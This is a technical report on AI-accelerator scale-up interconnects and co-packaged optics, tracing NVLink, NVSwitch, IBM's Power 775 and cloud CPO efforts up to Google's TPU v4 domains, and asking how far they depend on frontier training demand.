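# Scale-up interconnect and co-packaged optics: how far they depend on AI cluster demand

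## What scale-up interconnect and co-packaged optics are

A scale-up interconnect is the set of cables and switches that joins a group of AI accelerators so that each chip can read and write the others' memory directly, or nearly so. Accelerators are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers call the group a scale-up domain. NVIDIA's scale-up interconnect is NVLink, and an NVL72 system has 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain. Co-packaged optics (CPO) is a newer way of building these links. It puts the parts that turn electrical signals into light inside the switch or accelerator package, so that fibre can replace copper and a domain can extend beyond a single rack.

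Both technologies have advanced while a handful of companies trained ever larger models, which raises the question of how far the technologies depend on that training. Frontier training means training the most capable new models, including the large experiments and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that go with it. If governments or the companies themselves imposed a binding halt on frontier training while existing models kept serving users, would gains from interconnect be the first gains in AI hardware to stop?

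In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026), who work at Google, recall that before large language models, a data centre usually ran a finished model on one chip, and only training needed a supercomputer. Someone who uses one chip at a time has no reason to pay for better links between chips. Ma and Patterson add that today's models are too big for one chip even when they only answer questions. The need for better links therefore depends on what accelerators send each other during training and inference, and on how long they wait for it.

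### Why a model runs on many accelerators

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of learned numbers called parameters. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes. Training often takes 4 to 10 times as much memory as the parameters alone, because the machine must also hold activations (the intermediate results of each layer), gradients (which show how to adjust each parameter) and the working data of the program that makes the adjustments. They also roughly estimate that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

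Engineers therefore divide the work in four main ways. Avesani and colleagues work through three of them for a small model with 128 million parameters on eight GPUs.

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes a different portion of the text. Before each parameter update, the accelerators combine their gradients through an all-reduce, which adds up a block of numbers across the group and returns the total to every member. The block is as large as the model's full set of gradients, 256 megabytes in the example, but the accelerators exchange it only once per update.

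In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a few consecutive layers and sends its activations to the next accelerator, which sends back the matching gradients. About 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction for every small batch of text, and only neighbouring accelerators exchange data.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across accelerators. Each accelerator then has only a partial result, and the group must add these together before it can continue. This typically happens four times per layer, twice on the forward pass through the model and twice on the backward pass that computes gradients. In the example, the forward pass requires an all-reduce of 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds. With the common ring method, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 of the block, or about 88 megabytes, so it must send 59 gigabytes a second for communication to keep up with computation.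 Data parallelism needs less than one gigabyte a second for the same model on the same hardware. This is why tensor parallelism usually runs on the fastest links available, leaving the slower ones to data parallelism.

The fourth way, expert parallelism, applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. When the experts are spread over many accelerators, tokens have to travel to their experts (the dispatch) and the results have to travel back (the combine). The volume of data need not be large. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, when the experts sit on only a few accelerators, expert parallelism moves at most as much data as a simple form of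 tensor parallelism. The traffic pattern is harder to handle, because any accelerator may need to reach any other and the pairs change from token to token. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a grid-shaped network of the kind Google uses for its TPUs works well for regular traffic around a ring but can become congested under this sort of load.

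### Training and inference

Training adjusts a model's parameters. Inference runs the finished model for users, in two phases that strain hardware differently. In the first, *prefill* (prompt processing), the accelerators process all tokens of the user's input at once. Each parameter they fetch from memory is used for many tokens, so arithmetic usually limits the speed, much as in training. In the second, *decode* (token-by-token generation), each new token depends on the one before, so the accelerators must fetch the parameters again at every step. They do little arithmetic with each parameter, so memory limits the speed.

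That rule has limits, because a server can generate text for many users together and reuse each parameter it fetches. *SPAD* (2025) finds that generation shifts towards the arithmetic limit when these batches are large. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no batch size removes the need to reread these caches.

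A training run lasts weeks and sends large blocks of data over the links. Generation has to produce answers within seconds, and its messages are often small. Ma and Patterson conclude from this that latency (the delay before data arrives) matters more for generation than bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second).

A calculation in DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) suggests that whether bandwidth or fixed delay matters more depends on the speed of the link. It assumes an accelerator that handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, so the total is roughly 6 megabytes. Moving that takes 121 microseconds over an ordinary network link of 50 gigabytes a second, and 6.7 microseconds at the 900 gigabytes a second of an NVL72 system. A fixed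 delay of three or four microseconds adds about 3% to the first time and about 50% to the second. Bandwidth is the bigger problem until a fast scale-up link solves it, which is one reason token generation benefits from large scale-up domains.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

A large cluster contains many scale-up domains, and a slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins them. NVIDIA says the scale-out network connects servers across the data centre, up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while the scale-up network lets the GPUs in one domain work as a single engine.

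In NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell-generation system, each GPU has nine times as much scale-up bandwidth as scale-out bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's figures. *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, an NVIDIA slide deck from August 2025, lists 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions. That is 900 gigabytes, or 7,200 gigabits, a second in one direction, compared with 800 gigabits a second for the GPU's scale-out connection. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, doubles the NVLink bandwidth.

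| | Scale-up | Scale-out |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, each direction (GB300 NVL72) | 7,200 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Latency | 100–250 nanoseconds | 2–10 microseconds |
| Reach | about 1 metre over passive copper | up to hundreds of metres over fibre |
| Energy | under 5 picojoules per bit | about 16 picojoules per bit |
| Accelerators joined | 72 here; under 1,024 in general | more than 100,000 |

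The latency, reach and energy values come from Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) gives similar latencies of a few hundred nanoseconds for scale-up and in the microsecond range for scale-out.

The ratio of nine is partly a buyer's choice. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs, an earlier Blackwell model. NVIDIA's reference design gave each GPU 400 gigabits a second of scale-out bandwidth. Meta wanted 800, so to fit the extra network cards it put 36 GPUs in each rack instead of 72 and cabled each pair of racks together into a 72-GPU domain.

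The latency row also needs care, because software at both ends probably took up most of the measured time. When DeepSeek timed a 64-byte message sent from the processor that controls the GPUs, it took 3.33 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8 over InfiniBand through a single switch. Programs benefit from a fast link's short delay only if they let the GPUs reach each other's memory without going through that software.

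Energy per bit matters because each GPU moves so much data. At 7,200 gigabits a second, every picojoule per bit adds 7.2 watts for each GPU and each direction of traffic. Five picojoules per bit would therefore take 36 watts, and the scale-out figure of 16 would take 115 watts, before the GPU does any computation. This has kept scale-up networks on copper, which limits them to short distances. Those distances shrink as lanes get faster. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach of passive copper at about one metre for lanes of 224 gigabits a second and expect only tens of centimetres at 448. Extra electronics in the cable can restore the signal. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives a reach of three metres at 200 gigabits a second for an additional 1.1 picojoules per bit.

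Designers choose among three main kinds of link:

- **Copper.** A passive copper cable carries the electrical signal straight from the SerDes of one chip (the circuit that sends and receives data serially over a lane) to the SerDes of another. It uses little power and rarely fails, but its reach holds the domain to one or two racks.
- **Pluggable optics.** The chip drives an electrical signal across the circuit board to a removable module, the pluggable transceiver, which converts it to light and sends it down a fibre. The link reaches across a data hall and a technician can swap the module, but it uses far more power than copper and, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*, optical links fail up to 100 times as often.
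- **Co-packaged optics.** The conversion to light happens inside the package of the switch or accelerator, so the electrical signal has only a short way to go and needs less energy to get there. The fibre keeps its long reach, though a fault in the optics now sits next to a very expensive chip.

### Radix

Reach limits how far apart the accelerators in a domain can be, while their number depends mainly on the radix of the switches, meaning the number of ports on each. One layer of switches with k ports each can connect at most k accelerators if every accelerator uses one port on each switch. The GB300 NVL72 is built this way, with 18 switch chips of 72 ports each and one link from every GPU to each chip. Using 18 chips in parallel multiplies each GPU's bandwidth but does not raise the limit of 72 GPUs.

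To go further, designers stack switches in layers. In a two-layer network each lower switch gives half its ports to accelerators and half to the upper layer. An upper switch can reach k lower switches, each with k/2 accelerators, for a total of k²/2. In general, L layers that preserve full bandwidth join

2(k/2)^L

accelerators. With k = 128, two layers join 8,192 of them; with k = 512, they join 131,072. DeepSeek's engineers give 2,048 endpoints for two layers of 64-port switches and 65,536 for three, as the formula predicts.

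Broadcom, a US chip company, announced a switch chip with k = 512 in June 2025. The chip, Tomahawk 6, has a total capacity of 102.4 terabits a second, which can serve 512 ports at 200 gigabits each. An analyst quoted in Broadcom's release says it can connect 512 accelerators one hop apart in a scale-up network, or 128K in a two-layer scale-out network. Because a switch chip's total capacity is fixed, adding ports makes each one slower. An accelerator would need links to 36 of these chips in parallel to get Blackwell's 7,200 gigabits a second.

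Extra layers of switches make a network more expensive, and every additional switch on the path adds delay. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that a network of 64-port switches costs $4,390 per endpoint with two layers and $7,500 with three. Scale-up networks, where delay matters most, often use a single layer, and the direct way to enlarge a single-layer domain is to use switches with a higher radix.

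### What faster links are worth

Accelerators can often compute and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek, for instance, splits each batch in two, so that one half can compute while the other half's tokens are on the network. The communication that cannot be hidden in this way, during which accelerators stand idle, is called exposed communication, and faster links save time only there. If exposed communication takes up a share c of each step and the links become f times faster, then

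speedup = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/f).

If c = 0.3, links twice as fast make the whole step 1.18 times as fast. Infinitely fast links would make it only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the step would take just as long. The share can be higher. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite work in which expert parallelism accounted for 47% of the forward pass, even over scale-up links of 7,200 gigabits a second. If none of this overlapped with computing, faster links could make the forward pass at most 1.89 times as fast.

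The share also changes when other hardware improves. Suppose c is 0.3 and the next chips compute twice as fast over the same links. The step becomes 1.54 times as fast, and exposed communication now takes up 46% of it. Doubling link speed would then make the step another 1.30 times as fast, compared with 1.18 times on the old chips. Part of the value of a better interconnect therefore comes from progress in chips, and slower progress in chips would lower the return on links.

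Bonato and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Microsoft, show how much c differs between jobs. They recorded the communication in real training runs and calculated how long each run would take with a faster or slower scale-out network and the same scale-up links. For Meta's Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, going from 100 to 200 gigabits a second roughly halved the time per step, which implies a c close to 1 at the slower speed. Going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network but saved little time. For Grok, an MoE model from xAI, bandwidth made hardly any difference on 4,096 GPUs, because computing dominated the run time. The two models ran on different machines, so the difference is not due to the models alone, and Bonato and colleagues warn that faster chips would expose more communication. Even so, the results are too far apart for a single value of c to describe all AI training.

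The formula's larger gap is its assumption that engineers divide the work the same way before and after the upgrade, whereas a larger domain lets them divide it differently. Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of an MoE model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. They compared scale-up links of 14,400 and 32,000 gigabits a second, first with both systems in domains of 512 GPU packages. With 256 experts per layer, training took 1.3 times as long on the slower links. Under the formula, that result implies a c of about 0.42 and a maximum speedup of 1.7 times, however fast the links. When they instead gave the slower system domains of 144 packages, the size they expected copper to allow, training took 2.7 times as long as on the faster system.

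No value of f could produce that second figure. It arises because the smaller domain cannot carry all the expert traffic, so the rest must cross an Ethernet network at 1,600 gigabits a second, a twentieth of the speed of the optical scale-up links. Lightmatter sells the faster of the two systems and the numbers come from an analytical model, so 2.7 is better read as a favourable case than as a forecast. Whatever the exact number, faster links shorten the waiting that a given division of work causes, and domain size determines which divisions are practical.

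## 2011 to 2022: the customers before large language models

Weather forecasters also divide one calculation among thousands of processors, which have to exchange data before they can continue. Forecasting centres and US weapons laboratories bought fast links for this work long before anyone trained a large language model. IBM put optics next to a switch chip for these customers in 2011, and NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2014 as a part for supercomputers. Cloud companies, which could have bought co-packaged optics in far larger quantities, became interested in them in 2019 but kept buying pluggable transceivers.

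### Optics in the Power 775

IBM developed the Power 775 supercomputer with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA awarded IBM $53.3 million in 2003, according to Nextgov's *DARPA awards pacts to juice computing* (2003), and $244 million in 2006, according to eWeek. *The IBM POWER7 HUB Module* (2010), by the IBM engineers Arimilli, Baumgartner and colleagues, lists the intended uses of DARPA's programme, among them weather prediction, ship design and looking after the nuclear stockpile.

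*The Power 775 Architecture at Scale* (Rajamony, Stephenson and Speight, 2013) says the design began in 2001 on the premise that communication would be the main difficulty in large machines. Each group of four processors shared a hub chip, a switch with 47 links to other hubs. Seven of these links were copper and stayed within a drawer of eight hubs. The other 40 were optical, and IBM mounted their 56 optical modules on the same ceramic package as the hub chip, an arrangement now called co-packaged optics. The optical links of one hub carried 280 gigabytes a second in each direction, a little under a third of the NVLink bandwidth of a single GPU in a GB300 NVL72.

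In Gazettabyte's *Boosting high-performance computing with optics*, IBM Fellow Ed Seminaro explained why IBM used fibre between drawers and copper inside them. At 10 gigabits a second per lane, a copper cable reached 7 metres, or 15 with extra electronics, which was too short to span a large machine. Getting so many copper cables out of one drawer was also difficult. With fibre, IBM could give each drawer enough links to keep any two of up to 16,384 compute nodes within three hops of each other. Inside the drawer, converting a signal to light and back would have added a few nanoseconds of delay, and over such short distances that would have reduced performance more than the optics improved it.

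IBM had worried about the cost, power and reliability of so much optics. Seminaro said IBM and its supplier Avago, which later bought Broadcom and took its name, had dealt with all three. Each optical module had twelve lanes but used only ten, leaving spares to replace any that failed. Power was still high by present standards. Arimilli and colleagues measured 3.2 picojoules per bit for the hub's transmitting circuits and 4.1 for its receiving circuits, so a link used 7.3 excluding the lasers, while a whole copper scale-up link now uses less than five.

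The machine performed as its designers intended. Rajamony and colleagues tested a system with 63,360 processor cores on benchmarks that depend mainly on communication. It was more than three times as fast as its nearest competitor at transposing a large matrix and more than four times as fast at updating random locations across the whole machine's memory.

Their third benchmark was a large Fourier transform, a common step in scientific simulation. It includes three rounds in which every processor sends data to every other, much as tokens travel between experts in an MoE model. With 1,000 nodes, their timing formula implies that these exchanges took about 54% of the run, even on a machine built for communication, so infinitely fast links would have made the calculation 2.2 times as fast. That is somewhat more than the share Bernadskiy and colleagues cite for expert parallelism. Scientists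 had as good a technical reason to want fast links as AI companies have now, but they had much less money to spend on them.

### Why IBM gave up Blue Waters

IBM's most prominent order was Blue Waters, a machine for the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, with a planned peak speed of 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations a second. The National Science Foundation provided $208 million, and NCSA chose IBM in 2007. The Daily Illini's *UI, IBM argued over substantial changes to Blue Waters* (2011) reported from released documents that, from early 2010, IBM asked for changes that would have delayed the project by about a year. A review board refused them. IBM terminated the contract on 6 August 2011. It took back the three racks it had delivered and returned $30 million.

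The joint statement in NCSA's *Blue Waters Update* (2011) attributed IBM's withdrawal to technology that was more complex, and needed more of IBM's money and technical support, than the company had expected. John Melchi of NCSA told HPCwire that continuing had become "financially unfeasible" for IBM, and NCSA believed the system met its technical requirements. HPCwire's *IBM Bails on Blue Waters Supercomputer* (2011) also cited an interview from the previous year in which an IBM marketing manager said the company no longer wanted revenue without profit. Robert Easter, the university's interim chancellor, wrote in a letter to IBM that the company "did not think it was making enough money."

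The list price of a full Power 775 system, with a peak of about 10.9 petaflops, was $1.5 billion, according to The Register's *IBM pushes BlueGene/Q to 100 petaflops* (2011). That was seven times the grant for Blue Waters, but large customers rarely pay list price, so IBM's loss would have been much smaller than the gap.

Other customers bought the machine on a smaller scale. The Register's list from November 2011 includes the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Environment Canada, the UK Met Office and two universities. The three weather services had used earlier IBM machines of the same family, so their software moved across easily. IBM's own BlueGene/Q was an alternative for buyers who wanted more computation for their money. It performed more than four times as many calculations per watt as the Power 775 on the standard Linpack test, according to The Register's figures.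 The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory ordered a BlueGene/Q with a peak speed of 20 petaflops.

IBM had too few customers to share the cost of the Blue Waters design, which it could use for little else. This does not show that the optics cost too much. Seminaro thought they had turned out cost-effective, and in its statement IBM blamed the technology as a whole, which included a custom hub chip, unusually dense packaging and water cooling. Cray took over the contract, and in 2012 IBM began to sell parts of the machine as storage servers, according to The Register's *IBM recasts Power 775 Blue Waters super as big data muncher* (2012). DARPA's money had been enough to develop an optical interconnect and get it working, but a market of weather centres and universities was too small to keep it going.

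### The first NVLink

NVIDIA also started with public money and scientific customers, but it put its new interconnect into a GPU that it could sell to others as well. In 2012 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, proposed to the US Department of Energy the research project that became NVLink and NVSwitch, according to Salian, in *Innovation to Impact*, an article on NVIDIA's blog. The department wanted exascale computers, capable of a quintillion calculations a second, for science and for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. It paid for research at several companies and then bought machines from them:

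| Year | Programme | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | FastForward | $62.5 million for five companies | Processors, memory, storage |
| 2013 | DesignForward | $25.4 million for five companies | Interconnects |
| 2014 | FastForward 2 | $99.2 million for five companies | Memory and whole nodes |
| 2014 | CORAL | $325 million | Buying Summit and Sierra |
| 2017 | PathForward | Over $260 million for six companies | Turning designs into products |

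NVIDIA's share of DesignForward was $8.5 million over two years, according to CDRinfo's *U.S. Government Awards NVIDIA $8.5M for Exascale Research* (2013). The government paid at most 60% of the cost of such research, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so NVIDIA must have added at least $5.7 million of its own. These are small sums for a chip company. Matthew Bolitho, a director of architecture at NVIDIA, said the later PathForward programme gave the company a mandate to start early on technologies it had been considering for the future.

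The public money probably mattered more for NVSwitch than for the first NVLink. NVIDIA announced NVLink only four months after the DesignForward award, when much of the design must already have existed. insideHPC's *Nvidia Develops NVLink Interconnect for Next-Gen “Pascal” GPUs* (2014) mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that DARPA had paid for some of the underlying technology.

Until then, GPUs in a server had exchanged data over PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose connection that desktop computers also use. NVIDIA promised that NVLink would carry 80 to 200 gigabytes a second, 5 to 12 times as much as the PCIe of the day. Each link had eight lanes in each direction. A GPU had several links, which a server designer could combine into one wide connection or run separately to different chips. The first GPU with NVLink, the P100 of 2016, had four links. According to IntuitionLabs, they carried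 a total of 160 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, against about 32 over PCIe. Each NVLink lane therefore carried 20 gigabits a second, twice the lane speed of the Power 775's optics.

NVLink also made it practical for a program to use the memory of several GPUs together. A GPU's own addresses include part of another GPU's memory, so it can fetch data from there with an ordinary read over the link, without the server's main processor having to copy anything. GPUs could already do this over PCIe, but so slowly that programmers avoided it where they could.

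Each link connected a GPU to only one other chip. NVIDIA's first server with these links, the DGX-1, held eight GPUs with four links each, so no GPU could connect directly to all seven others. Data for a GPU without a direct link had to pass through another GPU or go over PCIe.

NVIDIA first presented NVLink as a technology for science. In a release about exascale supercomputers, NVIDIA (2014) announced that it had developed NVLink with IBM, which planned to build it into its own processors. In November 2014 the Department of Energy (2014) awarded $325 million for two machines with IBM processors and NVIDIA GPUs, Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Lawrence Livermore. In its announcement, the department cited nuclear deterrence, scientific discovery and the simulation of physical systems, and did not mention machine learning. Gupta's *What Is NVLink?*, written for NVIDIA, called the interconnect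 the backbone of both machines and named climate modelling and the safe storage of nuclear material among their aims.

In Summit, NVLink connected processors only within a node, which had six GPUs, so the word "backbone" overstates its reach. A Mellanox InfiniBand network connected the thousands of nodes. So the scientific customers paid for faster links inside a server but did not ask for a scale-up domain larger than a server.

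By the time the hardware was ready, deep learning had become a second market. NVIDIA launched the DGX-1 in April 2016 as a supercomputer for deep learning, two years before Summit opened. IBM changed its description too, and its *Meet two of the most powerful supercomputers on the planet* later advertised Summit and Sierra as "designed for data and AI."

### NVSwitch and the 16-GPU DGX-2

In 2018 NVIDIA put switches between the GPUs, so data no longer had to take indirect routes. *NVSwitch and DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018) describes a switch chip with 18 NVLink ports, each carrying 25 gigabytes a second in each direction. The DGX-2 server used twelve of these chips to connect 16 GPUs.

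The server had two boards, each with eight GPUs and six switches. Every GPU ran one of its six links to each switch on its board. Each switch used eight ports for these GPUs and eight more to reach a partner switch on the other board. All eight GPUs on one board could therefore send to the other at full speed at the same time, for a total of 1.2 terabytes a second in each direction. Any GPU could now read the memory of any other at up to 150 gigabytes a second, and a program could treat the server's 512 gigabytes of GPU memory as one pool.

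After the DGX-2, the size of a domain depended on the number of ports on each switch and the reach of the cables instead of the number of links on a GPU. NVIDIA still limited the domain to 16 GPUs, in one chassis about 45 centimetres high. At 25 gigabits a second per lane, the copper links inside the chassis did not need repeaters to restore the signal.

NVSwitch came out of the government-funded work. Larry Dennison, who led NVIDIA's part of DesignForward, ran the team that proposed a shared-memory network for GPUs and developed the first NVSwitch architecture, according to his NVIDIA profile, *Larry Dennison*. The DesignForward project had aimed for each node to send 500 million messages a second, of only 200 bytes each. Scientific programs send many such small messages, as language models would years later when generating text.

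The DGX-2 favoured deep learning. It could do 125 trillion calculations a second at the high precision that most simulations need, and 2,000 trillion at the low precision that suits neural networks. Alcorn's *Inside The World's Largest GPU* reports that NVIDIA benchmarked it against the DGX-1 for both kinds of customer, using the all-reduce for deep learning and the Fourier transform for science. At this size one product could serve both markets, so neither had to fund NVSwitch alone.

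By the early 2020s, NVLink seems to have no longer depended on its first customer, the Department of Energy. The department bought its first three exascale computers with processors from AMD and Intel, and all three use the Slingshot network, which Cray developed with money from the same programmes. The first, Frontier, started up in 2022. NVIDIA lost the largest scientific orders in the United States but kept developing NVLink for customers who wanted it for AI.

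### Why the cloud kept pluggable transceivers

Cloud companies run far more switches than supercomputing centres, and before 2023 most of those switches carried ordinary traffic between servers. In March 2019 Microsoft and Facebook set up a collaboration to write CPO specifications that would let different suppliers make compatible parts. A year later Intel demonstrated a 12.8-terabit-a-second switch chip in one package with optical engines, the components that convert between electrical and optical signals. Broadcom then developed Humboldt, which had twice that capacity. Its four optical engines handled half of the traffic, and the rest left the package over electrical connections. In August 2022 Broadcom announced a partnership with Tencent to bring Humboldt into the Chinese company's cloud.

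Large orders did not follow. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) dates the first products ready for deployment to 2025. Before the AI boom, suppliers had pitched CPO as useful for almost everything, from sensors to telecoms. The analyst firm CIR writes in Lightwave's *Co-Packaged Optics and the AI data center* (2026) that these pitches caused early excitement but did not sustain demand.

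CPO removes most of the 15 to 30 centimetres that the electrical signal otherwise travels to a pluggable transceiver, as well as a processor in each transceiver that cleans up the signal. Patel and colleagues estimate that this can more than halve the energy used per bit.

Operators did not need the saving badly enough to change how they bought and repaired equipment. Pluggable transceivers kept getting faster as switches did. They followed common standards, so operators could make several suppliers compete on price. A technician could replace a broken transceiver in minutes. CIR warns that a fault in co-packaged optics, by contrast, may mean replacing a circuit board or the whole switch. Optics beside a hot switch chip also age faster, and their wavelengths drift with temperature.

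Competition between suppliers can save a buyer more than cheaper parts do. For a more recent NVIDIA switch, Patel and colleagues put the cost of the optical engines and lasers at $35,000 to $40,000, about half the $72,000 cost of equivalent transceivers. But the switch maker also supplies these optics, and if it adds a gross margin of 60%, the buyer pays $80,000 or $90,000, more than the transceivers would cost. Cloud companies had the same reason in 2019 to be wary of buying their optics and switches from one supplier. The collaboration's common specifications would have helped only if several manufacturers had built to them.

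### Did co-packaged optics need AI demand?

CPO found few buyers before the AI boom and reached production during it. Those dates alone fit two explanations. CPO may have needed AI customers, or the technology may have been immature while copper still worked well enough, in which case CPO would have sold poorly before 2023 whoever the customers were.

The state of electrical links supports the second. CIR says they run into trouble at lane speeds of 112 and 224 gigabits a second and in switches with a capacity of about 51.2 terabits a second. The DGX-2's lanes ran at 25 gigabits a second, and the Humboldt switch had half that capacity. NVIDIA had good reason to want better links for its AI customers, but its optical links were still a research project in March 2019. AIwire (2019) reported Dally's target for them of 2 terabits a second per millimetre of chip edge at 2 picojoules per bit. More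 orders for AI servers in 2019 would probably have increased sales of copper links.

AI demand was neither necessary for the first co-packaged optics nor enough to make every AI customer want them. IBM's customers bought optics in the processor package in 2011, with no AI in view, because their machines had outgrown copper and they could evidently afford the alternative. In the scale-out networks of recent AI clusters, demand is enormous, but operators still mostly use pluggables. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues expected only limited adoption of the first CPO switches there. They calculated that replacing the transceivers in a three-layer network would save just 2% of a cluster's power, because networking uses only 9% of it.

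The two explanations overlap, however, because copper reaches its limits only when someone pays for faster lanes. Before 2023, the cloud companies were paying for them to carry their ordinary traffic. The capacity of Broadcom's largest switch chips rose from 12.8 terabits a second in 2017 to 51.2 in 2022, and CIR expects electrical connections to become a problem at 51.2. Cloud demand alone would probably have made CPO economical in switches, but later and with less urgency.

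The argument that the technology depends on AI demand is stronger for scale-up networks. Neither cloud companies nor the scientists who bought Summit had asked NVIDIA for a scale-up domain larger than one server. The closest precedent was the Power 775, which shared memory across thousands of nodes, but its market was too small for IBM. Without AI, NVIDIA would have had little reason to extend NVLink to distances at which copper fails.

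## 2020 to 2024: large training runs and the 72-GPU rack

After 2020, training runs grew much faster than scale-up domains. NVIDIA researchers used 3,072 GPUs for a large demonstration in 2021, and Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,000 in 2024. Both used scale-up domains of eight GPUs, half as many as in the DGX-2, and connected the domains through the scale-out network. Google already had 4,096 accelerators in one domain in 2020. NVIDIA offered a 256-GPU domain in 2022, which hardly anyone seems to have bought, and then a 72-GPU domain in 2024, which sold well.

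### Training on eight-GPU servers

A single GPU from 2017 would have needed about 288 years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) worked out how to divide such a job among servers with eight A100 GPUs each. Within each server, NVLink gave every GPU 300 gigabytes a second in each direction. Each GPU's InfiniBand connection to other servers carried 25 gigabytes a second, a twelfth as much.

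Their rule was to use tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, then to add pipeline parallelism across servers until the model fits in memory. Data parallelism takes up any GPUs that remain. The reason is the amount of data each method sends. For every small batch of text, tensor parallelism over t GPUs makes each of them send

8(t − 1)/t

blocks of activations per layer. Pipeline parallelism needs only two blocks for a whole group of layers, one on the forward pass and one on the backward pass. In their model with 146 billion parameters, each server held ten layers. A GPU therefore sent 70 blocks over NVLink for every two that had to leave the server.

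Narayanan and colleagues further reduced the traffic between servers. After each layer, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same activations, so a simple program sends eight identical copies to the next server. Their program instead sent a different eighth of the activations from each GPU, and the receiving GPUs combined the pieces over NVLink.

With these methods, training runs kept growing even though each domain had only eight GPUs. A trillion-parameter model ran at 52% of the GPUs' peak speed on 3,072 GPUs, compared with 44% for a small model on 32. Fully training the larger model would take an estimated 84 days.

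A larger domain could still have saved some time. A pipeline leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each parameter update, because the last stage has to wait for the first. With p stages and m small batches per update, the idle time as a fraction of useful computing time is

(p − 1)/m.

For 64 stages, as in the largest run, and 512 small batches, that is 12%. If tensor parallelism covered eight times as many GPUs, eight stages would be enough and the figure would fall to 1.4%. (Narayanan and colleagues reduced it in another way, by giving each GPU several short groups of layers instead of one long one, at the price of more communication.)

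But tensor parallelism also cuts the arithmetic into smaller pieces, which GPUs process less efficiently. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, recommend splitting each GPT-3 layer across only four of the eight H100s in a server. Tensor parallelism was therefore a weak reason to build larger domains for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. MoE models were a better reason, because their tokens may have to reach experts on any accelerator.

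### Where NVLink's bandwidth came from

The domain stayed small, but its links became much faster. The table lists lanes and bandwidth in one direction, except in the last column, which lists NVIDIA's advertised totals. The link counts for the A100 and H100 come from the notes of Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer.

| Generation | GPU | Lanes per GPU | Speed per lane | Bandwidth per GPU | Both directions |
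|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 1 | P100 (2016) | 32 | 20 Gb/s | 640 Gb/s | 160 GB/s |
| NVLink 2 | V100 (2017) | 48 | 25 Gb/s | 1,200 Gb/s | 300 GB/s |
| NVLink 3 | A100 (2020) | 48 | 50 Gb/s | 2,400 Gb/s | 600 GB/s |
| NVLink 4 | H100 (2022) | 36 | 100 Gb/s | 3,600 Gb/s | 900 GB/s |
| NVLink 5 | B200 (2024) | 36 | 200 Gb/s | 7,200 Gb/s | 1,800 GB/s |

Bandwidth per GPU grew by a factor of 11.25. Lane speed contributed a factor of 10 and the number of lanes only 1.125.

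Faster lanes also made larger domains possible. In 2018 an NVLink port needed eight lanes to carry 25 gigabytes a second, and in 2024 a port carried 50 with two lanes. The first NVSwitch chip had 18 ports of eight lanes, and the chip in the NVL72 has 72 ports of two. Both have 144 lanes in each direction, but the newer chip has four times as many ports, so a single layer of switches can connect 72 GPUs.

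Cloud companies were paying for faster Ethernet lanes in the same years, so NVIDIA did not have to create the market for such circuits alone. But it could adopt each speed increase without waiting for the committee that sets the PCIe standard. According to NVIDIA, NVLink had more than seven times the bandwidth of the newest PCIe in 2022.

### Google's 4,096-chip domains

Google's TPU v4 had about the same bandwidth as an A100. Each chip had six links of 50 gigabytes a second, for a total of 300 in each direction. Google used these links to build a much larger domain. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail.

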